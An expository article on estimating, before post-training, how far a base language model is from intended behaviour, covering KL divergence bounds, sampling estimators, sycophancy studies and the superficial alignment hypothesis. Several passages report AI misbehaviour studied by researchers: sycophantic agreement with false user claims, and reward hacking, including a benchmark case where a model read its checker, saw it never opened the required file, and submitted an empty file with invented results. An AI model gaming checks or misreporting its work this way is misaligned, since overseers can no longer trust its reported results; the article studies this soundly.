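# Measuring How Far a Base Model Is from Intended Behaviour Before Training

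## What the gap is and what it is meant to predict

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Developers then train it further so that it answers questions, follows instructions and tells people when they are wrong. The gap is the difference between what the base model does by default and what its developers intend. A developer who could measure the gap before this further training could choose a better base model or call off a training run that was going to fail.

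### From continuing text to answering questions

A base model continues whatever text it receives. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical handbook on training language models with rewards, gives the example of asking a base model for the capital of France. The model may reply by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training text. It has the knowledge to answer the question but does not reliably do so.

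Post-training covers all the later training that shapes behaviour. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. SFT works well for format but less well for qualities such as tone or harmlessness. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that such qualities are hard to write down as one correct response. So developers collect preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual next steps. A second network, the reward model, learns from people's comparisons to predict which answer they prefer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers skip the reward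 model and train on the pairs directly, usually with direct preference optimization (DPO).

RL of this kind normally carries a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Drift is measured by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become since the start. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a model corrects a certain mistake in 20% of its answers before training and 90% after, the trained model's divergence from the starting model is about 1.15 nats, counting only whether each answer makes the correction. The starting model's divergence from the trained model is about 1.36 nats, so the order matters. Counting the exact wording as well can raise these figures but not lower them. The penalty exists because reward models make mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in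 *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe its purpose as keeping the model near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, where its errors are hopefully small.

Developers don't need a reward model when a program can check the result. The program passes or fails an answer by testing whether the final number matches or the code runs. Verma warns that although flattery can't change the result of this test, the program may be checking the wrong thing.

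### No distance without a written target

Suppose a user writes: "Since antibiotics cure the flu, how many days should I take them?" The intended behaviour in conversation is to explain that flu is viral and that antibiotics do not work on it. Going along with the mistake would be sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. How far is a base model from the intended behaviour?

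It depends on the test. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three published sycophancy tests on three open model families at each public stage of training. One test counts how often a model drops a correct answer after a user's rebuttals. The base version of OLMo 3 7B, a model whose makers publish its data and its intermediate versions, did so 78.4% of the time and the finished version 67.9%. Another counts agreement with the user's opinions, and there the rate rose from 71.6% to 93.5%. On a test of flattering or evasive personal advice it rose from 52.9% to 86.8%. Post-training thus moved one model closer to the target on one test and further away on two, and the directions were the same in the other two families. (Base models often write malformed replies, which the researchers filtered out, so the base figures are rougher than the rest.)

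Small changes of wording matter too. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 models from five lineages. When the question included a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B", every base model shifted towards B. When the user instead objected after the answer, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models they could measure mostly kept their correct answers, while released models gave up more than half of their weakly held correct answers. Base models therefore start with a gap if the target is to ignore a false claim in the question, but if the target is to keep a correct answer when the user objects, they start close to it and post-training moves them away.

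This seems to clash with the 78.4% above, which also comes from users pushing back, but the tests use different objections and answer formats. The rebuttals that Yang and colleagues used escalate to justifications and citations, while the bare objection offers neither a reason nor an alternative. Findings on OLMo 3 7B also disagree. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage, where Yang and colleagues saw rises of two to four percentage points. The term "sycophancy" is too loose to define the behaviour from which a model's distance is measured.

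Developers write targets down in four forms, and each permits a different measurement before training.

The most familiar form of target is a set of example answers. If a doctor writes twenty good replies to the antibiotics question, one can compute the probability that the model gives to each without generating any text. But a reply can correct the user well in words the doctor did not choose, and this calculation counts the difference in wording as distance. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring coverage instead, which is whether the model gives good answers enough probability for repeated sampling to find one. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence between the target distribution and the model kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage better predicted whether the best of many samples would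 succeed. Unlike coverage, the divergence also grew with the length of the answer. The two measures can therefore rank the same models differently, even when the target is the same.

With preference pairs, we can check whether the model gives more probability to the correcting reply than to the agreeing one, and by how much. This takes little compute, but it measures only the relative probability of the two replies. A model may favour the better reply and still have almost no chance of writing either.

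More can be measured when the target is a reward. One can sample answers from the model, score them, and look at the average score, the spread, and which traits go with high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, scored answers to prompts containing false beliefs and found that on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the false belief scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. On those prompts, the written target favours behaviour that isn't intended.

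Finally, a pass/fail check counts successes. The success rate and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, are easy to understand. Neither gives credit for a near miss, so a model that scores zero may be one step from the answer or nowhere near it.

### Three things to predict

People want to use the gap to predict three things. The first is training difficulty, meaning how many steps and samples a run will take and how likely it is to fail. The second is the required optimization, meaning how far the model must move from its start, measured in KL divergence. The third is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. There are good reasons to doubt that a model close to its target will do well on all three.

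Difficulty depends heavily on how the reward gives credit. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce a film quote about a box of chocolates. The base model Qwen3-1.7B produced it in 0.48% of samples. RL raised the rate to 10% with a pass/fail reward and to nearly 50% with a graded reward, which scored each attempt by how few edits separated it from the quote. The starting model and the target behaviour were the same in both cases. Verma explains that such stalls usually happen because RL reinforces the better attempts, and if every attempt scores zero there is no better attempt to reinforce.

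The same researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, on a competition mathematics problem. Its success rate rose from 3.9% to 10.2% with a pass/fail reward, and to 92.2% with credit for intermediate steps. This was a single problem, and the researchers could design the partial credit around its known solution, so the result is no reason to expect gains of that size in ordinary training. It still shows that the starting success rate does not determine how difficult training will be.

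As a behaviour gets rarer, the required optimization grows much more slowly than the expected wait for a first success. The smallest KL divergence that turns a model with success rate p into one that always succeeds is the natural logarithm of 1/p. That is 5.3 nats for the film quote, at 0.48%, and 13.8 nats for a behaviour that appears once in a million answers. The divergence is less than three times as large, but the expected wait rises from about 200 samples to a million. A model can therefore be fairly close in KL divergence to one that always succeeds, while training with a pass/fail reward has almost no chance of getting it there.

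To define reward hacking, we need to distinguish the proxy reward, which is the score that training optimizes, from the true reward, which is the quality that the score stands for. If a check on the antibiotics question passes any reply containing the word "virus", then "five days will clear the virus" passes, even though antibiotics don't treat viruses. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a stricter definition, in which a proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward across the model's behaviour before optimization, and hacking has occurred when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. Verma reports a similar case, in which the training score stayed at 0.50 while real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

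This can happen even when the KL divergence is small. Kwa and colleagues proved that if a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, so that very rare answers get enormous undeserved scores, a model can have a divergence arbitrarily close to zero and an arbitrarily high average proxy reward, with almost no gain in true reward. The model only has to produce those answers very rarely. The open reward models they examined mostly looked light-tailed, so this is probably not the usual case, but it is still worth guarding against.

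A measurement on the base model also cannot determine the risk by itself. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave models multi-step computing tasks with shortcuts available. In one run, the model read the script that would check its work, found that the script never opened the required file, and submitted an empty file with invented results. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. Both were trained from the same base model, so any measurement of that model's distance from honest work would be the same for both. The comparison covers only two models, and their whole post-training differs, so it cannot show which part of post-training was responsible.

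### Which model, and when

*Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models, uses "base model" to mean a model that has had pretraining but no post-training. The starting model is the one a particular training run begins from. It may be a base model, but often it has already been through SFT. The two are easy to confuse because RL papers tend to call any starting model the "base policy". If the gap is measured on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, earlier post-training has already altered it.

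A base model may already have been trained on instructions and answers. Many developers end pretraining with a phase called mid-training, which uses a smaller, better selection of text that may include them. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 741 saved versions of models from 30 lineages. At the end of OLMo 3 7B's main pretraining phase, an opposing opinion from the user made the model 24 percentage points more likely to change its verdict than a neutral remark did. Two thousand steps into mid-training, the difference was 59 points. The published base model was saved after this increase.

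The timing of the measurement also matters. Measuring before any training takes few resources, and a developer can use the result to compare several plans. Measuring during a run takes more resources but reflects the training recipe. Huang and Cai tried to predict which moral questions would make a released model give way under pressure. They first accounted for how each earlier version answered without pressure. Across six released models, when the pressure was an opposing opinion, the base model's pattern of yielding then removed at most 15% of the remaining error, compared with 85 to 98% for the checkpoint after preference training. The checkpoint's high figure is unsurprising because it is nearly the finished model. The base model's low figure is more informative, though the figure was much higher (33 to 94%, on a broader measure) for five models that went straight from the base into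 RL.

Early readings can also mislead. In the film-quote experiment, the base model Qwen2-7B made no visible progress under the pass/fail reward for about 40 steps and then reached 99.9%, so anyone who had judged the run at step 30 would have stopped it.

A base model may have a single distance from intended behaviour, which KL divergence, success rates and preference margins all measure imperfectly. If so, these measures should mostly rank models in the same order, and that order should stay the same when the reward or training method changes. Alternatively, no such distance exists, and one can only predict how a particular reward and training recipe will affect a particular starting model. The film quote example supports the second view, but it is a toy task, and it is unclear whether the same is true of the behaviour developers care about.

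## Estimating the divergence from samples

KL divergence compares two models, but only the base model exists before training. A developer can sample it and compute the probability it assigns to any text. The developer has to use a distribution derived from the written target in place of the trained model, so the calculation depends on the form of the target. All logarithms below are natural.

### Pass/fail targets

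Suppose the base model gives an acceptable answer to a prompt with probability p. We can make a new model by conditioning on acceptability, which means discarding every unacceptable answer and keeping the relative probabilities of the acceptable ones. Each acceptable answer is then 1/p times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the new model's answers. Since the factor is the same for all of them, the divergence is log(1/p), the minimum stated in the previous section.

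To see why no other way of making every answer acceptable has a smaller divergence, write a for the base model, g for the conditioned model and q for any model that gives only acceptable answers. On an acceptable answer g = a/p, so

log(q/a) = log(q/g) + log(g/a) = log(q/g) + log(1/p).

Averaging over q's answers gives

KL(q from a) = KL(q from g) + log(1/p).

A KL divergence is never negative, so q's divergence from the base model is at least log(1/p), and it equals log(1/p) only when q is g. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives this proof. It also points out that if one acceptable sentence is 100 times likelier than another under the base model, it is still 100 times likelier under g, so conditioning doesn't distort what the model has learned.

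For p = 1/1000 the divergence is log 1000, or 6.9 nats. Reaching only 50% acceptable answers costs much less. The cheapest way to reach a success rate s is to multiply the probability of every acceptable answer by s/p and that of every other answer by (1−s)/(1−p), which costs

s log(s/p) + (1−s) log((1−s)/(1−p)).

With s = 0.5 and p = 0.001, this is 0.5 × log 500 + 0.5 × log 0.5005 = 3.11 − 0.35, or about 2.8 nats.

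These figures are for one prompt, and pooling prompts before taking the logarithm underestimates the divergence. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on half of the prompts and once in 10,000 tries on the rest. Its overall success rate is 25%, which gives a pooled estimate of log 4, or 1.4 nats. But the average of log(1/p) over the prompts is 4.95 nats, which is the average divergence required to succeed on all of them.

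Real training will usually move a model further from the base model than log(1/p). Kim and colleagues note that fine-tuning never gives any text a probability of exactly zero. They also prove that for some base models and checks, no practical model that writes one token at a time can reproduce g exactly (assuming P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check). The divergence also depends on the training method. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with four RL methods. All four raised accuracy on a standard test from 45.8% to between 57% and 58%, but the reported divergence from the base model ranged from 0.069 to 0.151. An estimate made before training can give the minimum divergence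 a target requires, but not how much more a particular method will add.

The simplest way to estimate log(1/p) is to draw N answers, count the k acceptable ones and take log(N/k). The error is about 1/√k nats, or about a third of a nat with ten acceptable answers. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, found an unbiased estimator, whose expected value is exactly log(1/p). It draws answers until the first acceptable one appears, on try M, and computes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M−1). Success on the fifth try gives 2.08 nats, and success on the first gives zero. For a rare behaviour, a single estimate is typically off by about 1.3 nats, so many must be averaged.

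### Targets written as a reward

Most rewards take many values, so there is no fixed set of acceptable answers to condition on. RL with a KL penalty trades reward against drift, and the best possible result of that trade has a known form. In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, it is

trained(y) = base(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z.

Here r(y) is the reward of answer y, β is the tilt strength, and Z is the average of exp(βr) over the base model's answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Many papers instead use β for the size of the penalty, which is the reciprocal of the tilt strength. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the tilt as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

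The divergence follows quickly. Dividing by base(y) and taking logarithms gives log(trained(y)/base(y)) = β r(y) − log Z. Averaging over the trained model's answers gives

KL = β × (mean reward of the trained model) − log Z.

A pass/fail reward makes a good check on this, because we already know what the answers should be. With reward 1 for success, 0 for failure and p = 1/1000, the formula gives:

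| Tilt strength β | Success rate after training | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | 10% | 0.4 |
| 6.9 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 9.1 | 90% | 5.9 |
| 11.5 | 99% | 6.8 |
| no limit | 100% | 6.9 |

The 50% row matches the earlier calculation, and the divergence levels off at log(1/p) however strong the tilt becomes.

The formula contains the trained model's mean reward, which we can estimate before training by applying importance sampling to the base model's answers. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another, by weighting each sample according to how much likelier it is under the first. We draw N answers from the base model and give each the weight exp(βr). The average weight estimates Z, and the weighted average of the rewards estimates the trained model's mean reward. For example, suppose four answers score 0, 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The weights are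 1, 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Their average is 3.03, whose logarithm is 1.11, and the weighted mean reward is 1.45. The estimated divergence is 1.45 − 1.11, or 0.34 nats.

Brantley and colleagues built a training method on part of this calculation. Before training starts, they sample eight answers to every prompt from the base model and use them to estimate log Z for that prompt. They tried between 1 and 32 answers per prompt with a 3B base model, and accuracy after training levelled off at about eight.

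This doesn't show that eight answers can measure a large gap. In terms of tilt strength, the researchers estimated log Z at β = 2 and then trained at β = 1000. The sampling error in their theoretical guarantee grows with either e^β − 1 or 1/p, whichever is smaller. At β = 2 the first quantity is only 6.4, so a few answers are enough even if correct ones are very rare. At β = 1000 the smaller quantity is 1/p, so more samples are needed when correct answers are rarer. The estimate of log Z is also too low on average, because it is the logarithm of a sample average, but this bias shrinks as the sample grows.

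Best-of-n sampling is another way to estimate the gap, and it doesn't require choosing β. One draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the best of 64 answers is good enough on average, then some model with the same divergence from the base model as best-of-64 sampling meets the target.

To find that divergence, rank the base model's answers by reward and let u be the fraction that score no higher than a given answer. Under the base model, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Keeping the best of n draws multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n × u^(n−1). The average logarithm of this factor is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. For the best of n draws, the average of log u is −1/n, which gives

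KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

For n = 64 this is 3.2 nats.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers have often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that the same answer is rarely sampled twice. Roughly, the formula is accurate when n times the base probability of the chosen answer is far below one, and it can be wrong by any amount when that product is large. If a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other, always giving the better answer produces a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, so no value of n can produce more. The formula gives 1.40 nats at n = 10 and keeps growing with n.

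Short factual questions come close to this case. When the researchers asked an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters for the capital of France, the formula was already loose at n of about 20. It should be tighter for replies several sentences long, which rarely repeat word for word. Because the formula never underestimates the divergence, it remains an upper bound on how far the model needs to move.

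### Targets given as example answers

Suppose that the target is the doctor's twenty replies to the question about antibiotics and flu. The obvious measurement is the log-loss, which is the average of −log base(y) over the replies. This is not the divergence. It splits into two parts:

log-loss = average of log(target(y)/base(y)) + average of −log target(y).

The first part is the KL divergence of the target from the base model. The second is the target's entropy, which measures how much the doctor's replies vary. We don't know the entropy, because we have twenty replies but don't know how likely the doctor was to write each one.

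Entropy can easily be the larger part of the log-loss. If the doctor picks evenly among 1,000 phrasings, and 5% of the base model's answers use those same phrasings, also evenly, then each phrasing has a base probability of 1/20,000 and the log-loss is 9.9 nats. Of these, 3.0 are divergence (log 20) and 6.9 are entropy (log 1,000). A longer reply offers more choices of wording, so log-loss tends to grow with length even if the base model is no less likely to give the right advice. Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't help, because the total still includes the entropy.

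Phrasing also affects the divergence itself. The doctor's replies are all acceptable, so the result for q above applies to them. Their divergence from the base model is log(1/p) plus an extra amount for how the doctor's wording differs from that of the base model's own acceptable answers. Entropy can't be negative either, so

log(1/p) ≤ divergence ≤ log-loss.

The total log-loss of a single acceptable reply gives an upper bound on log(1/p), since p can't be smaller than the probability of that reply. This works even for behaviours so rare that no practical number of samples would contain one. But the bound is usually very loose. For example, a 40-token reply at 1.5 nats per token only shows that log(1/p) is at most 60 nats.

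We could tighten the ceiling by estimating the target's entropy and subtracting it, but only if we assume something about the target. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that without such assumptions, N samples cannot guarantee that the entropy is much above 2 log N. For a thousand replies, that limit is about 14 nats plus a small constant, while the true entropy of paragraph-length advice could be far higher.

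A lower bound on the divergence is easier to get. We score the same replies under a second model and subtract its log-loss from the base model's. The entropy cancels, and the difference is at most the divergence, apart from sampling error. If the base model's log-loss is 60 nats and the second model's is 45, the divergence is at least 15 nats. The second model could be a copy of the base model trained on some of the doctor's other replies, or the base model with a few of those replies in its prompt. The same cancellation lets a developer compare two base models, because the difference in their log-losses on the same replies equals the difference in their divergences. The comparison still counts style, so a model that writes more like the doctor may score better than one that corrects users more often.

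McAllester and Stratos tested subtracting log-losses on artificial data, in batches of 128 samples, where the true divergence was 106.3 nats. Subtraction gave 104.2 nats, while six other estimators gave between 4.9 and 62. They had to fit models for both log-losses, so their result was an estimate with no guarantee. A developer who can read the base model's exact probabilities is in a better position.

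### What N samples can establish

Pass/fail checks and rewards come with no examples of good answers, so the estimate depends on whether sampling finds any. If N samples contain no acceptable answer, we can be 95% confident that the true rate p is below about 3/N, because a rate of 3/N would produce N failures only about 5% of the time. A thousand failures therefore give a lower bound on the gap of log 333, or 5.8 nats, but no upper bound, since p could be one in 2,000, one in a billion or zero.

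The importance-sampling estimate fails badly here. If all thousand answers score zero, all the weights are equal, the estimate of Z is 1, and the estimated divergence is zero. The estimate also can't exceed log N, even if a single answer carries all the weight, because it equals log N minus the entropy of the normalized weights. With a thousand samples, the estimate is therefore at most 6.9 nats, however large the true divergence is.

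In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that importance sampling needs about exp(KL) samples, and that a much smaller sample will probably give a wrong answer. Their theorem covers reward-tilted distributions and the estimation of Z. A gap of 3 nats therefore needs about 20 samples, 7 nats about 1,100, 10 nats about 22,000, and 20 nats nearly half a billion. For a pass/fail target, exp(KL) is 1/p, the expected number of samples needed to get one success.

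The threshold is approximate because it assumes that the log weights stay fairly close to their average under the target. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) stresses that the full theorem includes a term for how often they stray. The guarantee also improves slowly, since the error term in *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, and halving it takes sixteen times as many samples. But the same paper describes a case where the KL divergence is finite and the estimator's expected squared error is infinite, so the usual variance-based calculation would wrongly suggest that no sample is large enough.

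It is also hard to tell from a sample whether it was big enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated 100 flips of a fair coin and reweighted them to stand for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, which was misleading about the actual error. They suggest trusting the estimate only if the largest weight's share of the total is small on average, say below 1%. This test is better, but they admit it can miss a rare answer that matters a great deal. For example, a sample of a thousand failures that missed such an answer would pass, since each failure would have 0.1% of the weight.

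McAllester and Stratos proved that no method can use N base samples to guarantee a divergence above log N without assuming something about the distributions, even if we know the target completely. If we alter the base model so that one answer in N, on average, comes from the target, the target's divergence from the altered model is at most log N. But at least a quarter of the time, N samples from the altered model will include none of the inserted answers and will look just like samples from the original. So any method that confidently reported a divergence above log N for the original would too often report the same for the altered model, where it would be false. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a version of this limit for when we have only samples from both distributions.

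The proof applies only to estimates made from base samples alone. Subtracting log-losses works because good answers have already been supplied and the base model's probabilities for them are available. With a reward, a developer can sample from another model that finds high-reward answers more often, then reweight those answers. Researchers have tried to estimate how often very rare exploits occur this way.

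Estimating the divergence is much easier after training because we can sample from the trained model. Computing it exactly is still intractable for language models, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes, but we can compute each sampled answer's probability under both models and average the logarithm of the ratio. This average is unbiased but noisy, and can even be negative. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) reduce the noise by computing the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled text, then adding up the results. The sum is still unbiased, can't be negative, and never has a higher variance than the plain average.

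They tested it on a GPT-2 model that had been trained on film reviews and then trained with DPO to make its reviews positive. With one sample for each of 512 prompts, the plain average and their method both gave an average divergence of 6.76 nats, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.11 respectively. A popular alternative, designed to avoid negative values, gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. By the exp(KL) rule, measuring a gap of 6.76 nats with base samples alone would take about 860 samples for a single prompt.

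Before training, a developer can measure the gap only if the base model already produces the intended behaviour often enough to count. With 10,000 samples per prompt and a pass/fail check, this works down to a success rate of about one in a thousand, which corresponds to a gap of 6.9 nats. At that rate, the developer can expect about ten successes, enough to estimate the gap to within about 0.3 nats. If none of the 10,000 samples succeeds, the developer learns only that the gap is probably above 8.1 nats. Example answers can provide an upper bound, but it may be tens of nats higher.

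## How far aligned models turned out to be from their base models

After training, anyone with the weights of both the base and aligned models can compare them directly. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared such models token by token and found them surprisingly close. Newer models have long since replaced the ones they used, but researchers still use the method and argue about what the result means.

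### Looking up each token in the base model's ranking

The aligned model (their term for a model after post-training) answers a question, always choosing its most likely next token. At each position in the answer, the base model receives the question and the answer so far, and ranks every possible next token by probability. The position is unshifted if the aligned model's token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower. For example, if the aligned model continues "Antibiotics do" with "not", and "not" is the base model's fifth choice, the position is shifted.

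Lin and colleagues ran this analysis on 1,000 instructions with Llama-2-7b and its chat version, which was trained with SFT and then RL from human preferences. Of the chat model's tokens, 77.7% were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal, and the remaining 7.8% were shifted. They also compared two models post-trained with SFT alone, Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7b-Instruct, with their base models, Llama-2-7b and Mistral-7b. They reported that 5 to 7% of tokens were shifted in all three pairs, slightly below the 7.8% implied by their own average for Llama-2.

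Most of the shifted tokens concerned style or safety. Some opened an answer politely ("Thank", "Hello"), some introduced a list ("Here"), and others began a caveat or a refusal ("However", "sorry", "cannot"). Factual words mostly did not shift. In one answer that named the Chihuahua, the base model's first choices included the breed and most of the details about its size. The shifts were also concentrated early in the answer. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

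This comparison makes the models look closer than they are, because the base model always continues text that the aligned model wrote. The base model may predict every word after a helpful opening and still almost never produce such an opening itself. A small share of shifted tokens can also add up to a large KL divergence. If a 200-token answer has ten shifted tokens, each with a 1% probability under the base model and near certainty under the aligned one, each adds about log 100, or 4.6 nats. The total is 46 nats, far more than anyone could measure by sampling the base model. Much of that divergence would come from wording that the target doesn't require, but the percentages of shifted tokens don't separate wording from substance.

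### Prompting the base model

If the base model needs help at only a few points, a prompt might be enough. Lin and colleagues wrote one called URIAL. It describes a helpful and responsible assistant and gives three fixed examples of questions with good answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. The answers are written in the style of a chat assistant. In one example, a user asks for ways to torture a friend, and the answer gives ethical objections and constructive advice. Since the prompt changes no weights, a developer can use it before any training to see how much of the intended behaviour the base model can already produce.

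They had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rate them for safety. The averages were:

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

By this measure, Llama-2-7b was 1.57 points behind its chat version with a simple template and 0.14 points behind with a good prompt. The two larger or stronger base models had no gap left.

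The result depends heavily on the prompt. Plain examples, without the assistant style or the description, raised Llama-2-7b's score only to 3.18. A developer therefore can't conclude from a low score that the behaviour is missing, because the prompt may have been poor. The raters may also have rewarded the style that the examples demonstrate, although people agreed with 87.8% of their pairwise judgments. Lin and colleagues expect that coding, mathematics and work as an agent may still require training. They also compared prompted scores only with those of finished models, so their results don't show whether a base model that responds well to prompting needs a shorter training run.

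The prompt closed less of the gap on harder questions. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) found that URIAL raised Llama-2-7b's helpfulness on controversial questions from 2.21 to 4.00, compared with 4.78 for the chat model. They then added examples answered by the aligned model and hints about what the answer should contain. The improved prompt made the base models' answers resemble the aligned model's as closely as the aligned model's answers resembled one another. They argue that if a prompt can reliably bring out a capacity, the model already has it. That is reasonable, but this version of the test needs a finished aligned model to imitate, so nobody could run it before training.

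A base model's uncertainty can also indicate, before training, where the model is likely to change. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, looked at how confident Llama-2-70b was at each position of its chat version's answers to school maths problems. The base model gave its first choice a probability below 50% at only 11% of positions, yet these included more than 80% of the shifted ones. A developer could run the same check on example answers before training, though it would not show how much training the changes will take.

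Fei and colleagues then let a small post-trained model write the next word wherever the large base model was uncertain. This raised Gemma-2-27b's average over 11 tests from 12.4% to 70.3%, close to the 74.4% scored by its post-trained version. The small model alone scored 55.7%, so the large base model's abilities also contributed to the result.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues took their results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2023 after turning a 65-billion-parameter base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 examples. The hypothesis holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment teaches the model which of the many formats it has picked up to use with people. If this is right, the gap between a base model and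 its intended behaviour is mostly one of format, and closing it should take little training.

The superficial alignment hypothesis is hard to test because its main terms are undefined. Some critics took it to predict that a few examples should bring a model to its best performance, and found that on many tasks more data kept helping. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague terms with a number, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. Such a program may contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the lengths they report are upper bounds on it.

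On school maths problems, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest of them, OLMo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs brought no substantial further gain. The smallest model, SmolLM3 3B, stopped improving only at about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. After post-training, making the program longer than about a kilobyte made little difference, though post-training had included training data for this benchmark.

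The hypothesis therefore holds up well if a developer wants decent performance, but poorly if they want the best the model can reach. On a single task, the same base model can be half a kilobyte from one performance target and gigabytes from another.

Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that, from the middle layers onward, swapping the internal states representing a text between the base and post-trained versions of a model did not change the model's judgment of the text. But in some models, including Gemma 3, post-training reduced the information available at the position where the model gives its answer. Post-training had left the representation of the text largely intact but changed how the model used it.

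### When a few tokens decide the answer

Some shifted tokens change the substance of a reply, not just its format. In a 40-token reply about antibiotics and flu, the two models might agree on every token except the word "not". The reply would be 97.5% unshifted, but that one word would determine whether the medical advice was correct. Lin and colleagues' scores show how much can depend on a small share of tokens. With a simple template, Llama-2-7b scored 1.57 out of 5 for safety, while the chat model scored 5.00.

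Refusals are an extreme case. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argued that safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests this happens because base models tend to continue as they have begun. After "I cannot help with", the base model already makes the rest of a refusal likely, so training has almost nothing left to correct there and nearly all the learning happens at the start. A low average shift is then a warning sign, because the model may have learned to begin refusals and little else.

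*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) points out that averaged measures such as KL divergence can't show which tokens matter, and counts the individual tokens that the base model still favours. The count was higher for harmful prompts with adversarial openings than for ordinary ones, but the two Llama models compared came from different releases, which may account for part of the difference. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) looks for the decisive tokens by comparing the probabilities that the aligned and base models give to each token in the aligned model's answers to harmful questions.

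The average also depends on the choice of prompts. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a model trained to reason about safety before it answers. Its divergence from the base model stayed high throughout its answers to safety prompts but was very low on general prompts. Its average divergence would therefore depend mostly on the proportion of safety prompts in the test.

### One starting model, several distances

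Models that reason at length before answering don't move back towards the base model in the way that chat models do. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a 32B reasoning model with the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The share of positions where the two models' first choices of token differed fell to about 20% early in the answer, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. The differences were concentrated at the start of sentences, in words such as "wait" and "alternatively". The gap in size can't be the whole explanation, because a 1.5B reasoning model trained on similar data agreed closely with the 32B one throughout.

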